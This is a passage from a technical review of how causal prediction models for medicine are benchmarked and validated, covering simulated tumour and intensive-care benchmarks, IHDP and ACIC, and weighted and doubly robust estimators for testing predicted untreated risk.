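where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. D is the tumour's average diameter over the previous 15 days, and D_max is the maximum diameter, about 13 cm. The researcher sets the strength of confounding with γ. At γ = 0, every patient has a 50% chance of each treatment. At γ = 4, the chance is 27% for a tumour at a quarter of the maximum diameter and 73% for one at three-quarters. At γ = 10, those chances are 8% and 92%, so the training data contain few small tumours that received treatment and few large ones that did not.

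Melnychuk and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 simulated patients. For each test patient, they reran the simulation from a given day under several treatment plans and compared the resulting tumor volumes with the model's predictions. Single-dose plans give one dose of chemotherapy or radiotherapy on one of the following days. Random plans can include either treatment, or both, on any day. The error is the root mean squared error as a percentage of 1,150 cm³, the tumor volume at which a simulated patient dies, so an error of 1% is 11.5 cm³.

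### Intensive care patients with simulated treatments

Melnychuk and colleagues also built a widely used semi-synthetic benchmark from MIMIC-III, a later version of the intensive care database used in the dialysis demonstration. They selected 1,000 patients who stayed at least 20 hours and kept their age, gender, ethnicity and 25 hourly vital signs. They then simulated each patient's untreated outcome as the sum of four parts: a general trend (rapid decline, mild decline or stability), a random curve unique to the patient, an effect of the real vital signs, and noise.

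Next, they simulated three treatments. A patient's chance of receiving each one in a given hour depended on their vital signs and recent outcomes. A treatment's effect on the outcome is largest just after the patient receives it, then fades. Since the outcomes have no natural unit, the benchmark measures error in standard deviations.

The patient characteristics are realistic, but the vital signs stay as the hospital recorded them regardless of the simulated treatment. In a real patient, a drug that changed the outcome would often change the vital signs too, and doctors would react to both. The simulator also makes a treatment work better in patients who were more likely to receive it, which may not be true of real drugs.

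### IHDP and ACIC

The standard benchmark for a single treatment decision is IHDP, which uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of support for premature babies with low birth weight. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) describes how Jennifer Hill created the benchmark.

The covariates are 25 real characteristics of 747 infants. Hill created confounding by removing the treated infants whose mothers were not white, which left 139 treated infants and 608 untreated ones. A model therefore has to extrapolate to predict how infants with nonwhite mothers would do with treatment.

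She then simulated the outcomes. In the version that most researchers use, the average outcomes without and with treatment are

μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β) and μ₁(x) = xβ − ω.

Here x is the infant's characteristics, A is a fixed offset, and β is a list of random weights, about 60% of which are zero. The constant ω makes the average effect among treated infants equal to 4. If an infant's weighted sum xβ rises by 1, the treated outcome rises by 1, but the untreated outcome is multiplied by 2.7.

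The true effect for each infant is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), and the error score is the root mean squared difference between true and predicted effects. If a model is wrong by 1 for one infant and by 3 for another, its score is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.2. Researchers usually repeat the test with 100 random draws of the weights and average the scores.

The Atlantic Causal Inference Competition (ACIC) of 2016 used the same approach on a larger scale. Its organisers took 58 real characteristics of 4,802 people from a study of pregnancy and childbirth and created 77 settings, which differed in the outcome formula, the amount of confounding and how much the treatment effect varied.

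### How error grows

Melnychuk and colleagues (2022) measured how stronger confounding and longer horizons affect error. The table gives their percentage errors on the tumour simulator with single-dose plans.

| Model | γ = 0, 2 days | γ = 0, 6 days | γ = 4, 2 days | γ = 4, 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.11 | 1.83 |
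| G-Net | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.58 |
| Linear marginal structural model | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.51 | 2.41 |

For most models, lengthening the prediction horizon increases error more when there is confounding. As the horizon goes from two to six days, the counterfactual recurrent network's error rises by 0.11 points without confounding and by 0.72 points with it.

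Error can also fall as the horizon lengthens, however. With random plans and γ = 4, the Causal Transformer's error fell from 1.06% at two days to 0.93% at six. Random plans contain more treatment, so the tumours shrink and the errors in their predicted volume get smaller.

Hess and colleagues later tested much stronger confounding at a horizon of two days. As γ increased from 10 to 20, the error of their IGC-Net rose from 3.13% to 3.71%, and the Causal Transformer's from 3.44% to 4.49%. On semi-synthetic intensive care data with 1,000 training samples, IGC-Net's error rose from 0.30 standard deviations at two hours to 0.54 at six, and G-Net's from 0.56 to 1.03.

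With 3,000 training samples, IGC-Net's six-hour error fell to 0.48, while the Causal Transformer's stayed at about 0.6. More data reduces random error but not bias, so the result fits Hess and colleagues' argument that the Causal Transformer does not properly adjust for later confounders. But G-Net, which does adjust for them, did not improve with more data either.

In *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested PICLE-PFN on the tumour simulator and six semi-synthetic intensive care settings. Like the network from Zare and colleagues, PICLE-PFN is pretrained on simulated tasks. Averaged over horizons from 2 to 10 steps, its error was the lowest in six of the seven settings and the third lowest in the other. On tumours, its error was 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the Causal Transformer and 0.30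 for IGC-Net.

Simulation also lets researchers check a model's uncertainty estimates. In two of the intensive care settings, PICLE-PFN's 95% intervals contained the true average outcome about 90% of the time, while IGC-Net's intervals were far too narrow.

### Benchmarks that favour particular methods

Curth and van der Schaar investigated why neural networks beat causal forests, which average many decision trees, on IHDP. They found that the formulas used to generate the outcomes explained much of the difference. The untreated outcome follows an exponential curve, and tree-based methods fit its steep end poorly. The treated and untreated outcomes also differ so much in shape that predicting each one and subtracting is easier than estimating the effect directly, as a causal forest does.

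They then kept the same patients and treatments but changed one formula, adding the untreated outcome to the treated one so that the treatment effect became a simple weighted sum. Almost all the rankings reversed, and the causal forest came first.

Averaging the scores distorts the comparison further. The standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 to 51.51 across the 100 draws, so the average error mostly reflects the few draws with very large effects. Causal forests did best in the draws where the effects varied little.

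On the ACIC data, in contrast, forests did better than neural networks. The organisers had converted 27 count variables to yes/no form before simulating the outcomes, which suits decision trees. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the neural networks the converted variables, the networks' predictions improved substantially, while the forests' predictions did not change.

Models also do better on the tumour simulator when they share its structure. In *Beyond Low Error*, Zmysłowski, Turner and Dubrawski (2026) built a network that predicts the tumour's volume as a multiple of its previous volume, as the simulator's equation does. It beat all 13 published models they tested. Versions that added or subtracted volume instead had larger errors. They designed the network to demonstrate this effect and do not propose it for real patients.

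How the models rank depends on the details of the test, even on the same simulator. The table ranks four older models in the four studies, from lowest error (1) to highest (4).

| Test on the tumour simulator | Causal Transformer | Counterfactual recurrent network | G-Net | Recurrent marginal structural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer study (γ = 4, 6 days, single-dose plans) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
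| IGC-Net study (γ = 10, 2 days) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| PICLE-PFN study (average of 2 to 10 days) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| *Beyond Low Error* (γ = 10, 5 days, single-dose plans) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the studies differed in training and tuning. Still, the recurrent marginal structural network ranked first in one study and last in another, so readers need the details of the test to judge a claim that a new model beats it.

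### Low error without learning the treatment effect

A bigger problem is that a model can score well on the tumour simulator without learning what treatment does. Zmysłowski and colleagues tested a baseline that repeats the last measured tumour volume and ignores the treatment plan. With single-dose plans at γ = 10, its error five days ahead was 5.1%, lower than that of ten of the 13 published models. The Causal Transformer's error was 7.1%. One dose changes a tumour so little that the choice of plan explained only 5.5% of the variation in outcomes. Most of the rest came from differences between patients.

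With random plans, the choice of plan explained 21.5% of the variation, and predicting that each tumour would stay at its last volume beat only two of the published models. But the largest tenth of tumours still accounted for 84% to 94% of each model's squared error, so the overall score barely reflected how well the models predicted the other tumours.

The researchers therefore measured how well each model predicted the differences between plans for the same patient. For the smaller half of tumours, 12 of the 13 published models, though meant to compare treatment plans, did worse on average than assuming that every plan has the same result. Tuning may explain part of this poor performance, since the researchers ran many of the models with settings that earlier developers had chosen for γ = 4.

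In *Treatment persistence drives estimator performance in longitudinal causal inference*, Gaiotti, Poletto and colleagues (2026) tested five methods in nine simulated scenarios that varied treatment persistence and the complexity of the formulas. Persistence affected the methods' performance most. In the tumour simulator, treatment can start and stop from one day to the next, so good results there may not apply to a drug like a statin, which many people take for years.

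One remedy is to repeat a study on a simulator with a different structure. *Best for which estimand?* (2026) did this for four findings about methods for time-varying treatments. Three held up, but the fourth, on sensitivity to the choice of model, differed in size on the new simulator.

### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

In the standard tumour and intensive care benchmarks, treatment depends only on chance and on information given to the models. Exchangeability therefore holds by design, although it is the assumption most likely to fail in real records. These benchmarks test how well a method adjusts for recorded confounders but do not test the effect of unrecorded ones.

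*SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 ways of estimating how treatment changes the time until an event such as death. It used 40 synthetic datasets, which combined eight sets of conditions with five patterns of survival. Some datasets had hidden confounders, some included patients who had no chance of receiving one of the treatments, and in some, patients dropped out for reasons related to their survival. No method was best across all the datasets. When these problems were severe, one of the simplest methods, a single survival model with treatment as an input, was among the more robust, but only in the sense that its estimates were less wrong than those of the alternatives.

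Chen and colleagues added a hidden variable to one of their intensive care settings that affected both treatment and outcome at every step. As they made it stronger, the Causal Transformer's error grew, while PICLE-PFN and IGC-Net stayed fairly stable. This stability may depend on the kind of hidden variable. A hidden trait that affects every outcome leaves traces in the patient's earlier outcomes, which the models can use, but a doctor's impression that a patient looks worse today may leave no such trace. Chen and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee stability under unobserved confounding in general.

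Despite these limits, Poinsot and colleagues argued in 2025 that synthetic experiments are still necessary. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that only a simulation lets researchers see the true effect and change one assumption at a time, but that researchers should state their design choices openly and stress-test them. This is a good argument for simulations that vary the assumptions, but a weaker one for reporting another average score on IHDP.

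### Simulators fitted to real data

Researchers can also make the tests more realistic by training a generative model on real patient records and using it to simulate outcomes with and without treatment, instead of inventing a formula for them. Curth and van der Schaar call this promising, but they expect such a simulator to favour methods that resemble that model. Hidden confounding in the records would also distort the simulator's "true" effects, and, as in the HIV study, comparing simulated outcomes with real ones would not reveal the distortion.

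A more cautious option is to keep the real outcomes of untreated patients and simulate only the effect of treatment. A few datasets, such as Twins, need no simulated outcomes. In Twins, one twin of each pair counts as treated and the other as untreated, so each twin's outcome stands in for what would have happened to the other.

### Confounded samples drawn from trials

Researchers can also start from a randomised trial and add confounding to it. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) describes how to do this by selecting participants non-randomly. The researcher applies the method under test to only the selected participants and compares its estimate with the result of the full trial.

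The earlier hospital has 1,000 patients, and a coin toss again decides who is treated. A researcher keeps 80% of the treated severe cases, 80% of the untreated mild cases, and 20% of the remaining patients.

| Group | In the trial | In the sample | Deaths in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 250 | 200 | 40 |
| Mild, treated | 250 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 250 | 50 | 20 |
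| Mild, untreated | 250 | 200 | 20 |

All the outcomes in the sample are real. Among its patients, 17% of those treated and 16% of those untreated die, the same misleading figures that doctors' choices produced before. The correct figures, from the full trial, are 12.5% and 25%. A good method should recover them from the sample if it has data on severity. The researcher can also withhold severity to see how hidden confounding affects the method's estimates.

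*RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) found that selecting the sample with an earlier algorithm could bias even estimators that were given the correct models. In a benchmark built that way, error caused by the sampling would be mistaken for error in the method being tested. The paper proposes an algorithm that provably avoids this problem.

Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, applied the idea to predicted benefit on a large scale. They drew 43,200 samples from 12 datasets and tested 16 models. Because nobody knows each person's true effect, they could not calculate the error directly, but they could split it up:

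average (true − predicted)² = average true² + [average predicted² − 2 × average (true × predicted)].

The first part is unknown but the same for every model. A trial gives an unbiased estimate of the part in brackets, because the researcher knows each participant's chance of treatment. A model that predicts no effect for anyone scores zero on that part, so a model with a positive score is worse than no model. If the true benefit is 2 points for everyone and a model predicts 5, it scores 25 − 20 = 5.

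By this measure, 62% of the estimates were worse than predicting zero effect. Even in cases where at least one model did better than predicting zero, 80% of the estimates were worse than predicting the same average effect for everyone. These figures are about the difference between two risks, which is harder to predict than either risk, so they do not rule out useful predictions of untreated risk. But they suggest that the methods' success on simulated data is due in large part to the large, simple effects that researchers build into it.

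### From benchmarks to real patients

Panagopoulos tested whether rankings carry over to real data by comparing 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets, most of them versions of IHDP, and five real ones. On the real data, the study used measures that do not require knowing individual effects, such as how much treatment helped the fifth of people a method predicted would benefit most. The rankings from semi-simulated data did not transfer. In one case, the order of the methods changed even though the real and semi-simulated datasets contained the same people with the same treatments and differed only in the outcomes. Most of the real datasets came from marketing, so the result may not apply fully to medicine.

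Chen and colleagues ran a small test on real intensive care patients, where they could score predictions only under the treatment each patient received. PICLE-PFN's error for blood pressure two steps ahead was 0.730 standard deviations, and IGC-Net's was 0.736. On simulated tumours, PICLE-PFN's error had been about a third lower than IGC-Net's. The two tasks differ, but a hospital choosing between the models should not expect PICLE-PFN's advantage to be as large as it was on tumours.

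A bad result on these benchmarks is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model cannot distinguish between treatment plans after training on 10,000 simulated patients whose records include every confounder, there is little reason to trust its comparisons in a real hospital. A good result shows that a method can find the right answer when the records contain the reasons for treatment and patients respond much as the simulated ones do. Developers have to study a particular hospital's doctors and patients to find out whether those conditions hold there.

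## Validation with records of routine care

Most hospitals can test a model of untreated risk only on their own records, in which some patients received the treatment. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes of all patients, or of only the untreated patients, can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Two misleading comparisons

In the hospital with 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill patients, a model that correctly predicts an untreated risk of 25% for every patient would predict 250 deaths without treatment. Only 165 patients died, because treatment prevented the other 85 deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio, a simple measure of calibration that should be 1, is therefore 0.66, and the model looks badly miscalibrated even though its predictions are correct.

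Among the 500 untreated patients, 80 died and the model predicted 125 deaths, a ratio of 0.64. The gap arises because the untreated patients were mostly mild cases, and treatment can't explain it. A model that wrongly predicted a 16% risk for everyone would get a ratio of exactly 1 in this comparison and a better Brier score, 0.1344 against 0.1425. If nobody had received treatment, the correct model would have had the better score, 0.1875 against 0.1956.

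When treatment can start at any time, comparing a model's predictions of untreated risk with the outcomes of never-treated patients is misleading, even if doctors choose whom to treat at random. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 10% of those still alive die each year without a drug, and that half of the survivors start the drug after the first year for reasons unrelated to their health. If nobody took it, 100 people would die in the first year and 90 in the second, a two-year risk of 19%. The people who never took the drug are the 100 who died in the first year and 450 of the survivors, 45 of whom die in the second year. Their risk is 145/550, or 26%, so a model that correctly predicts 19% appears to underestimate risk. This is immortal time bias, which also distorts models fitted only to never-treated patients.

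### Three ways to estimate the error

Boyer and colleagues derived estimators for the error a model would have if everyone received treatment a. If r is the model's prediction for a patient, the quantity to estimate is

E[(Y^a − r)²],

which for a yes/no outcome is the Brier score under treatment a. The estimators need consistency, exchangeability and positivity, as well as data on the confounders X.

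The weighting estimator is

(1/n) × Σ [I(A = a) / e(X)] × (Y − r)²,

where e(X) is the probability of receiving a. For the model that predicts 25%, the average squared error is 0.2625 among untreated severe cases and 0.1125 among untreated mild ones. With weights of 5 and 1.25, each group stands for 500 patients, so the estimate is the correct 0.1875. The same weights turn the 80 deaths into 250, and the observed-to-expected ratio becomes 1.

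The conditional-loss estimator uses a model of the error instead of a model of treatment. Let h(X) be the average squared error among patients with characteristics X who received a. The analyst predicts h(X) for every patient, whatever treatment they received, and takes the average:

(1/n) × Σ h(X).

For a yes/no outcome, the analyst needs to model only p(X), the risk of the event under a, instead of modeling the squared errors directly, which is awkward. The average squared error is p(X) × (1 − 2r) + r². For severe cases, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.2625, the same value as before.

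The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

(1/n) × Σ { h(X) + [I(A = a) / e(X)] × [(Y − r)² − h(X)] }.

If the analyst's model of the error ignored severity, it would give 0.1425 for everyone. The second term would then add 0.045 and bring the estimate back to 0.1875.

None of the three requires the prediction model to be correct, or even to be a counterfactual model, so a hospital could use them to check how well an ordinary score predicts untreated risk. However, the auxiliary models for e(X) or h(X) must be correct. Keogh and van Geloven stress that analysts should fit the treatment model to the validation data rather than reuse the one from development, since doctors in the two datasets may choose treatments differently.

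Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when the analyst understands how doctors choose treatments better than what causes the outcome, or when the outcome is very rare. They suggest conditional loss when the causes of the outcome are better understood. They also advise using these estimators when choosing between candidate models by cross-validation, because the ordinary error can lead a developer to pick the wrong model.

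To account for a change in medical practice, the analyst instead weights each patient by the probability of their treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the example hospital began treating half of its patients regardless of severity, mortality would rise from 16.5% to 18.75%, and a standard score that had been well calibrated would underestimate mortality.

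### Weighted calibration and AUC

To draw a calibration curve, the analyst groups patients by predicted risk and calculates the weighted proportion in each group who had the event, among those who received treatment *a*. The analyst can also smooth across predicted risk instead of grouping.

The AUC compares pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who did not. Both must have received a, and each pair gets the product of the two patients' weights:

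AUC under a = Σ w_i w_j × I(r_i > r_j) / Σ w_i w_j.

Here patient i had the event, patient j did not, and w is 1/e(X). Suppose a second model for the hospital predicts a risk of 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.68 among the untreated patients and 0.70 after weighting. The unweighted AUC is lower because few untreated patients are severe cases, so the predictions vary less in that group.

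An analyst can also estimate the AUC from an outcome model. The estimator uses every pair of patients and weights each pair by the predicted probability that, under a, one would have the event and the other would not.

### Simulations with a known answer

Boyer and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated patients, for whom they could calculate the true error. In their first experiment, a single predictor influenced both the treatment and a numerical outcome. About half of the patients received treatment, which lowered the outcome by 3 units. The researchers fitted one regression that ignored treatment and another that used inverse probability weights to predict the outcome without treatment. They also deliberately fitted both with a straight line where the true relationship was curved. The table gives the average mean squared errors over 10,000 simulations of 1,000 patients each.

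| Prediction model | Error on all observed outcomes | Weighted estimate | True error if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form, unweighted | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Correct form, weighted | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong form, unweighted | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Wrong form, weighted | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Anyone who judged the models by all observed outcomes would choose the unweighted one, although its true error is more than three times that of the weighted model. The weighted model predicts untreated outcomes almost perfectly, so its error of 1.0 is nearly all random noise. But half of the patients in the naive comparison received treatment, and their outcomes are 3 units lower than the untreated outcomes the model predicts. This difference adds 0.5 × 3², or 4.5, to the model's apparent error.

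The second experiment tested the effect of using wrong auxiliary models. It had three predictors and a yes/no outcome, and 55% of patients received treatment. The prediction model under test had a true Brier score of 0.211 and a true AUC of 0.784. Estimates from all observed outcomes were too low, by 2.1% for the Brier score (0.207) and 5.4% for the AUC (0.742). The table shows the size of the average error in the estimated Brier score. The wrong auxiliary models left out squared terms, and the flexible ones fitted smooth curves.

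| Estimator | Both auxiliary models correct | Treatment model wrong | Outcome model wrong | Both flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Conditional loss | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Doubly robust | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The doubly robust estimator still performed well when only one of the two models was wrong. When both were wrong, all three estimators were biased. When the treatment model was wrong, weighting did worse on the Brier score than no adjustment, so adjusting isn't always better.

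Weighting also produced the most variable estimates. Even with correct weights, the estimated Brier score had a standard deviation of about 0.016 across simulated datasets, nearly four times the naive estimate's bias of 0.004. In a small validation study, random error can easily be larger than the bias that the weights remove.

All three estimators should agree on average if the auxiliary models are right, so disagreement between them is a warning that one of those models may be wrong. The estimators differed noticeably when the researchers applied them to statins in an American cohort.

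### Strategies that last for years

Earlier methods, including those of Coston and colleagues, dealt with a single treatment decision and a yes/no outcome. In 2024, Keogh and van Geloven published a set of measures for time-to-event outcomes and for treatment strategies that patients sustain over time.

Their method artificially censors the validation data by ending each patient's follow-up when they depart from the strategy. It then reweights the patients who remain, as developers do when they estimate untreated risk. In the example where 10% of people die each year, all 1,000 count in the first year, including those who later take the drug. In the second year, each of the 450 untreated survivors counts as two people. This gives 100 + 2 × 45 = 190 deaths, or the correct two-year risk of 19%.

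To measure calibration, the analyst calculates the observed risk from a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve, which multiplies the shares of people who stay event-free over successive periods. The analyst then compares this risk with the average prediction, both overall and within each tenth of predicted risk.

The c-index uses pairs of patients in which one has an event before the prediction horizon while following the strategy, and the other is still event-free and following it then. Each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights at the time of the event. The c-index is the weighted share of these pairs in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk. The Brier score uses patients who had the event while following the strategy, weighted at the time of the event, and patients who reached the horizon without one, weighted at the horizon. Extra weights account for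 patients who leave the study early.

Keogh and van Geloven simulated a development dataset and a validation dataset, and predicted risk under two strategies, never treating and always treating. For each strategy, they also simulated an ideal validation dataset in which everyone followed it. They compared the results of their method and of the subset approach, which uses only patients who happened to follow the strategy, with the results from these ideal datasets.

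When the development and validation patients came from the same population, the model was well calibrated, and the weighted measures correctly showed this. For the never-treated strategy, the subset approach suggested that the model was miscalibrated and no better than predicting the average risk for everyone. This approach also overestimated the c-index.

In another scenario, the development patients had a higher underlying risk, so the model's predictions were too high for the validation patients. The weighted measures showed this overprediction. The subset approach, which had wrongly failed the good model, wrongly rated this one as better than predicting the average for the never-treated strategy.

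The remaining scenario added measurement error to one of the predictors in the validation data. High predicted risks became too high and low ones too low, although the average prediction was still right. The weighted measures also showed this and the resulting fall in the c-index.

When the assumptions were deliberately violated one at a time, the weighted estimates became biased. The bias was modest for discrimination but in some cases more serious for the observed-to-expected ratio, a measure of calibration. Calibration matters most when a doctor compares a predicted risk with a treatment threshold. The weighted estimates were still less biased than those from the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons, which is a good reason to prefer weighting, although the subset approach is a weak comparator.

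### Liver transplants

Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between January 2014 and April 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. They developed two models on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. One predicted risk with a transplant now, and the other risk with no transplant now or later.

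| Measure | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The scaled Brier score is the percentage by which a model improves on giving everyone the average risk.

Both models' predictions were close to right on average. Across tenths of predicted risk, the no-transplant model underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, a common sign of overfitting. The transplant model gave most people similar predictions and ranked them only slightly better than chance. A surgeon could use it to tell candidates roughly how people do after a transplant, but it would be little help in judging which of two candidates would do better. If a hospital allocated livers by the difference between the two predictions, the order of its list would depend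 mostly on the no-transplant model.

### Software for a single treatment decision

*ipeval*, by van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven, describes an R package that implements these estimators. The package calculates the weighted AUC, Brier score, observed-to-expected ratio and calibration plot for binary and time-to-event outcomes. So far it handles only a single choice between two treatments, but its developers plan to add sustained strategies. By default it prints the assumptions with the results, and it prompts the user to check for extreme weights.

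The package's documentation includes an example with simulated patients. Treatment lowers risk, but doctors give it mostly to patients already at higher risk. Two models predict risk using only treatment and one other predictor. One ignores this confounding and estimates that treatment raises risk, while the other adjusts for it with weights.

| Comparison | Model | AUC | Brier score | Observed-to-expected ratio |
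|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observed outcomes | Unadjusted | 0.764 | 0.197 | 0.997 |
| All observed outcomes | Adjusted | 0.739 | 0.208 | 0.977 |
| If nobody were treated | Unadjusted | 0.755 | 0.208 | 1.25 |
| If nobody were treated | Adjusted | 0.755 | 0.194 | 1.01 |
| If everybody were treated | Unadjusted | 0.760 | 0.208 | 0.806 |
| If everybody were treated | Adjusted | 0.760 | 0.196 | 0.967 |

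The unadjusted model performs best on all three measures when van Egeraat and colleagues evaluate predictions against observed outcomes, but a doctor who followed it would withhold a helpful treatment from everyone. It performs best partly because it uses treatment as a sign that a patient is sicker.

The two models have the same weighted AUC because, once everyone has the same treatment, both rank patients by the one remaining predictor. One of the models has the wrong sign for the treatment effect, which is clear from its calibration but can't be detected from the AUC.

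### Reconstructed survival times

Another approach, which Xu and colleagues used for statins, keeps everyone in the validation data but replaces each treated person's outcome with an estimate of when they would have had the event without treatment. The analyst then tests the model on the resulting data with ordinary methods.

Suppose that a statin multiplies the hazard by 0.75 and that a man's untreated hazard is constant. He starts the drug in year 2 and has a heart attack in year 12. His ten years on the drug carried as much risk as 7.5 years without it, so the analyst moves the heart attack to year 9.5, and it now counts as an event within ten years. If the hazard changes over time, the analyst does the same calculation on the cumulative hazard from a fitted model.

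The 0.75 is an assumption, and usually the same one that the developer built into the model. If the statin did nothing, the model would overestimate untreated risk, but the analyst would also have wrongly moved statin users' heart attacks earlier. The two errors would tend to match, so the model could look well calibrated. The method therefore assumes the effect that a full validation should test. Sperrin and colleagues, who used the method for their 2026 models of cardiovascular risk, acknowledge this. They use reconstructed times only to check whether the risks are right given the treatment effects, and treat whether those effects are right as a separate question.

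As a check, they reconstructed the times using drug effects 10% or 20% larger or smaller than those in the model. Across the whole cohort, the c-index changed by no more than 0.001, and in men the average calibration gap rose from about 0.1 to at most 0.2 percentage points. This is reassuring about the rest of the model, but it also means that a good result is very weak evidence that the drug effects are right, since the results are nearly the same when they are wrong. One likely reason is that only about 3% of the cohort took statins at the start, and 7% or 8% took blood pressure drugs. Among women already on statins, the average gap was 1.6 percentage points, and it ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 as the assumed statin effect changed.

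Sperrin and colleagues also tried artificial censoring and weighting on the same data, because that method does not use the model's treatment effects. Their Two-Component Model now looked miscalibrated, with average gaps of 0.5 to 0.9 points in women and 1.0 to 3.9 points in men, depending on the estimator.

They had good reasons not to judge the model by this result. Only about a fifth of the people who were taking neither type of drug at the start stayed off both and remained under observation for ten years. Among all those who started on neither, artificial censoring removed about half of the cardiovascular events but only 12% to 15% of the follow-up time, because the people most likely to have an event were also the most likely to start treatment. Half of the men had weights below 2.2, but the largest weight was more than 3 million.

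The most useful check tested whether similar weights could recover a known treatment effect, and they could not. One-year cardiovascular risk was estimated to be about 1.8 times as high with statins as without them, although trials show that statins lower it. In one of the ten-year analyses, the weighted data on 9 million people who were not taking blood pressure drugs had an effective sample size of 1, meaning that they held about as much information as data on one person. Weights that reverse the effect of a well-studied drug are not a reliable basis for judging calibration, so the study does not show whether the model is miscalibrated.

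### When doctors treat by a threshold

Validation also depends on positivity. If the example hospital treated all of its severe cases, no weighting could make the untreated mild cases represent the severe ones. A conditional-loss estimator would still give an estimate, but only by extrapolating from mild cases to severe ones, so the result would depend on the outcome model instead of on data.

Treating nearly all severe cases is almost as bad for validation as treating all of them. If doctors left only 5 of the 500 severe cases untreated, one more or one fewer death among those five would change the hospital-wide estimate of risk without treatment by 10 percentage points.

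Treatment guidelines based on risk scores make positivity less likely to hold. If every doctor prescribed a statin whenever the predicted risk reached 10%, nobody above that threshold would go untreated. Exchangeability would hold, because the score alone would determine treatment, but without positivity researchers could use the records to test predictions of untreated risk only below the threshold. In practice, some patients refuse treatment and some doctors disagree with the guideline, which leaves a few untreated people above the threshold. These people are probably unusual in ways that the records don't capture.

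Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluating only strategies that a large enough group in the data followed, and suggest that defining the strategy more pragmatically may help. An analyst could also keep only people who had a reasonable chance of either treatment. Sperrin and colleagues did this in some of their attempts to recover the drug effects, using a cut-off of 1%. Results from this approach apply only to the people kept, and a strictly enforced threshold would leave few of them.

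### Confounding that the model and its test share

Suppose now that the example hospital never recorded severity. A developer adjusts for age and sex, which are the same for everyone, and estimates the untreated risk at 16%. An analyst validating the model can adjust only for the same variables. Half of the patients went untreated, so she gives each untreated patient a weight of 2. The 80 deaths among them become 160, the model predicts 160, and the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. A rival model that correctly predicts a risk of 25% has a ratio of 0.64, so the hospital rejects it.

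A larger sample does not remove bias from an unmeasured confounder. Splitting the data at random does not remove it either, because the same variable is missing from both parts. The liver transplant results have this limitation. If surgeons passed over candidates who looked frail, and the registry did not record frailty, the no-transplant model would overestimate risk for the whole waiting list, and the validation would have the same bias.

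Records from a hospital with different treatment habits can sometimes reveal the problem. If doctors there treated half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones, 25% of their untreated patients would die, and the model that predicts 16% would have a ratio of 1.56. The analyst would know that something was wrong, but not what, since a sicker group of patients could produce the same ratio. If the doctors there also favoured severe cases to the same degree, the ratio would stay at 1.

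Boyer and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for performance estimates as well as for predictions. If the treated patients would have had 1 to 2.5 times the risk of the untreated ones without treatment, as assumed earlier, the true untreated risk is between 16% and 28%. The ratio is then between 0.64 and 1.12 for the model that predicts 25%, and between 1 and 1.75 for the model that predicts 16%. Both ranges include 1, so the hospital cannot determine from these records which model to use.

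## Randomised trial data as a test of predicted risk

The hospital that had not recorded severity could not tell from its records whether to use a model that predicts an untreated risk of 25% for everyone or one that predicts 16%. It can use a randomised trial to choose between them. If it assigns treatment by coin toss, about 125 of its 500 untreated patients die. The first model predicts 125 deaths, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 1. The second predicts 80, for a ratio of 1.56, so the hospital can reject the second model without knowing who was severely ill.

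Outcomes in the treated arm provide the same test for predictions of risk under treatment. A trial can also include untreated patients above a treatment threshold, who would be absent from ordinary records if clinicians followed the guideline strictly.

In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues simulated how randomising treatment affects validation. They developed a model of untreated risk on 1,000 untreated people and tested it on 1,000 others, half of whom received a treatment that halved the odds of the event. The table gives the average observed-to-expected ratio over 10,000 repetitions. The ratio would have been 1.00 in every row if nobody had received treatment.

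| Who received treatment | Everyone | Untreated only | Untreated only, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly people at higher risk, for recorded reasons | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Mostly people at higher risk, partly because of a strong hidden predictor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

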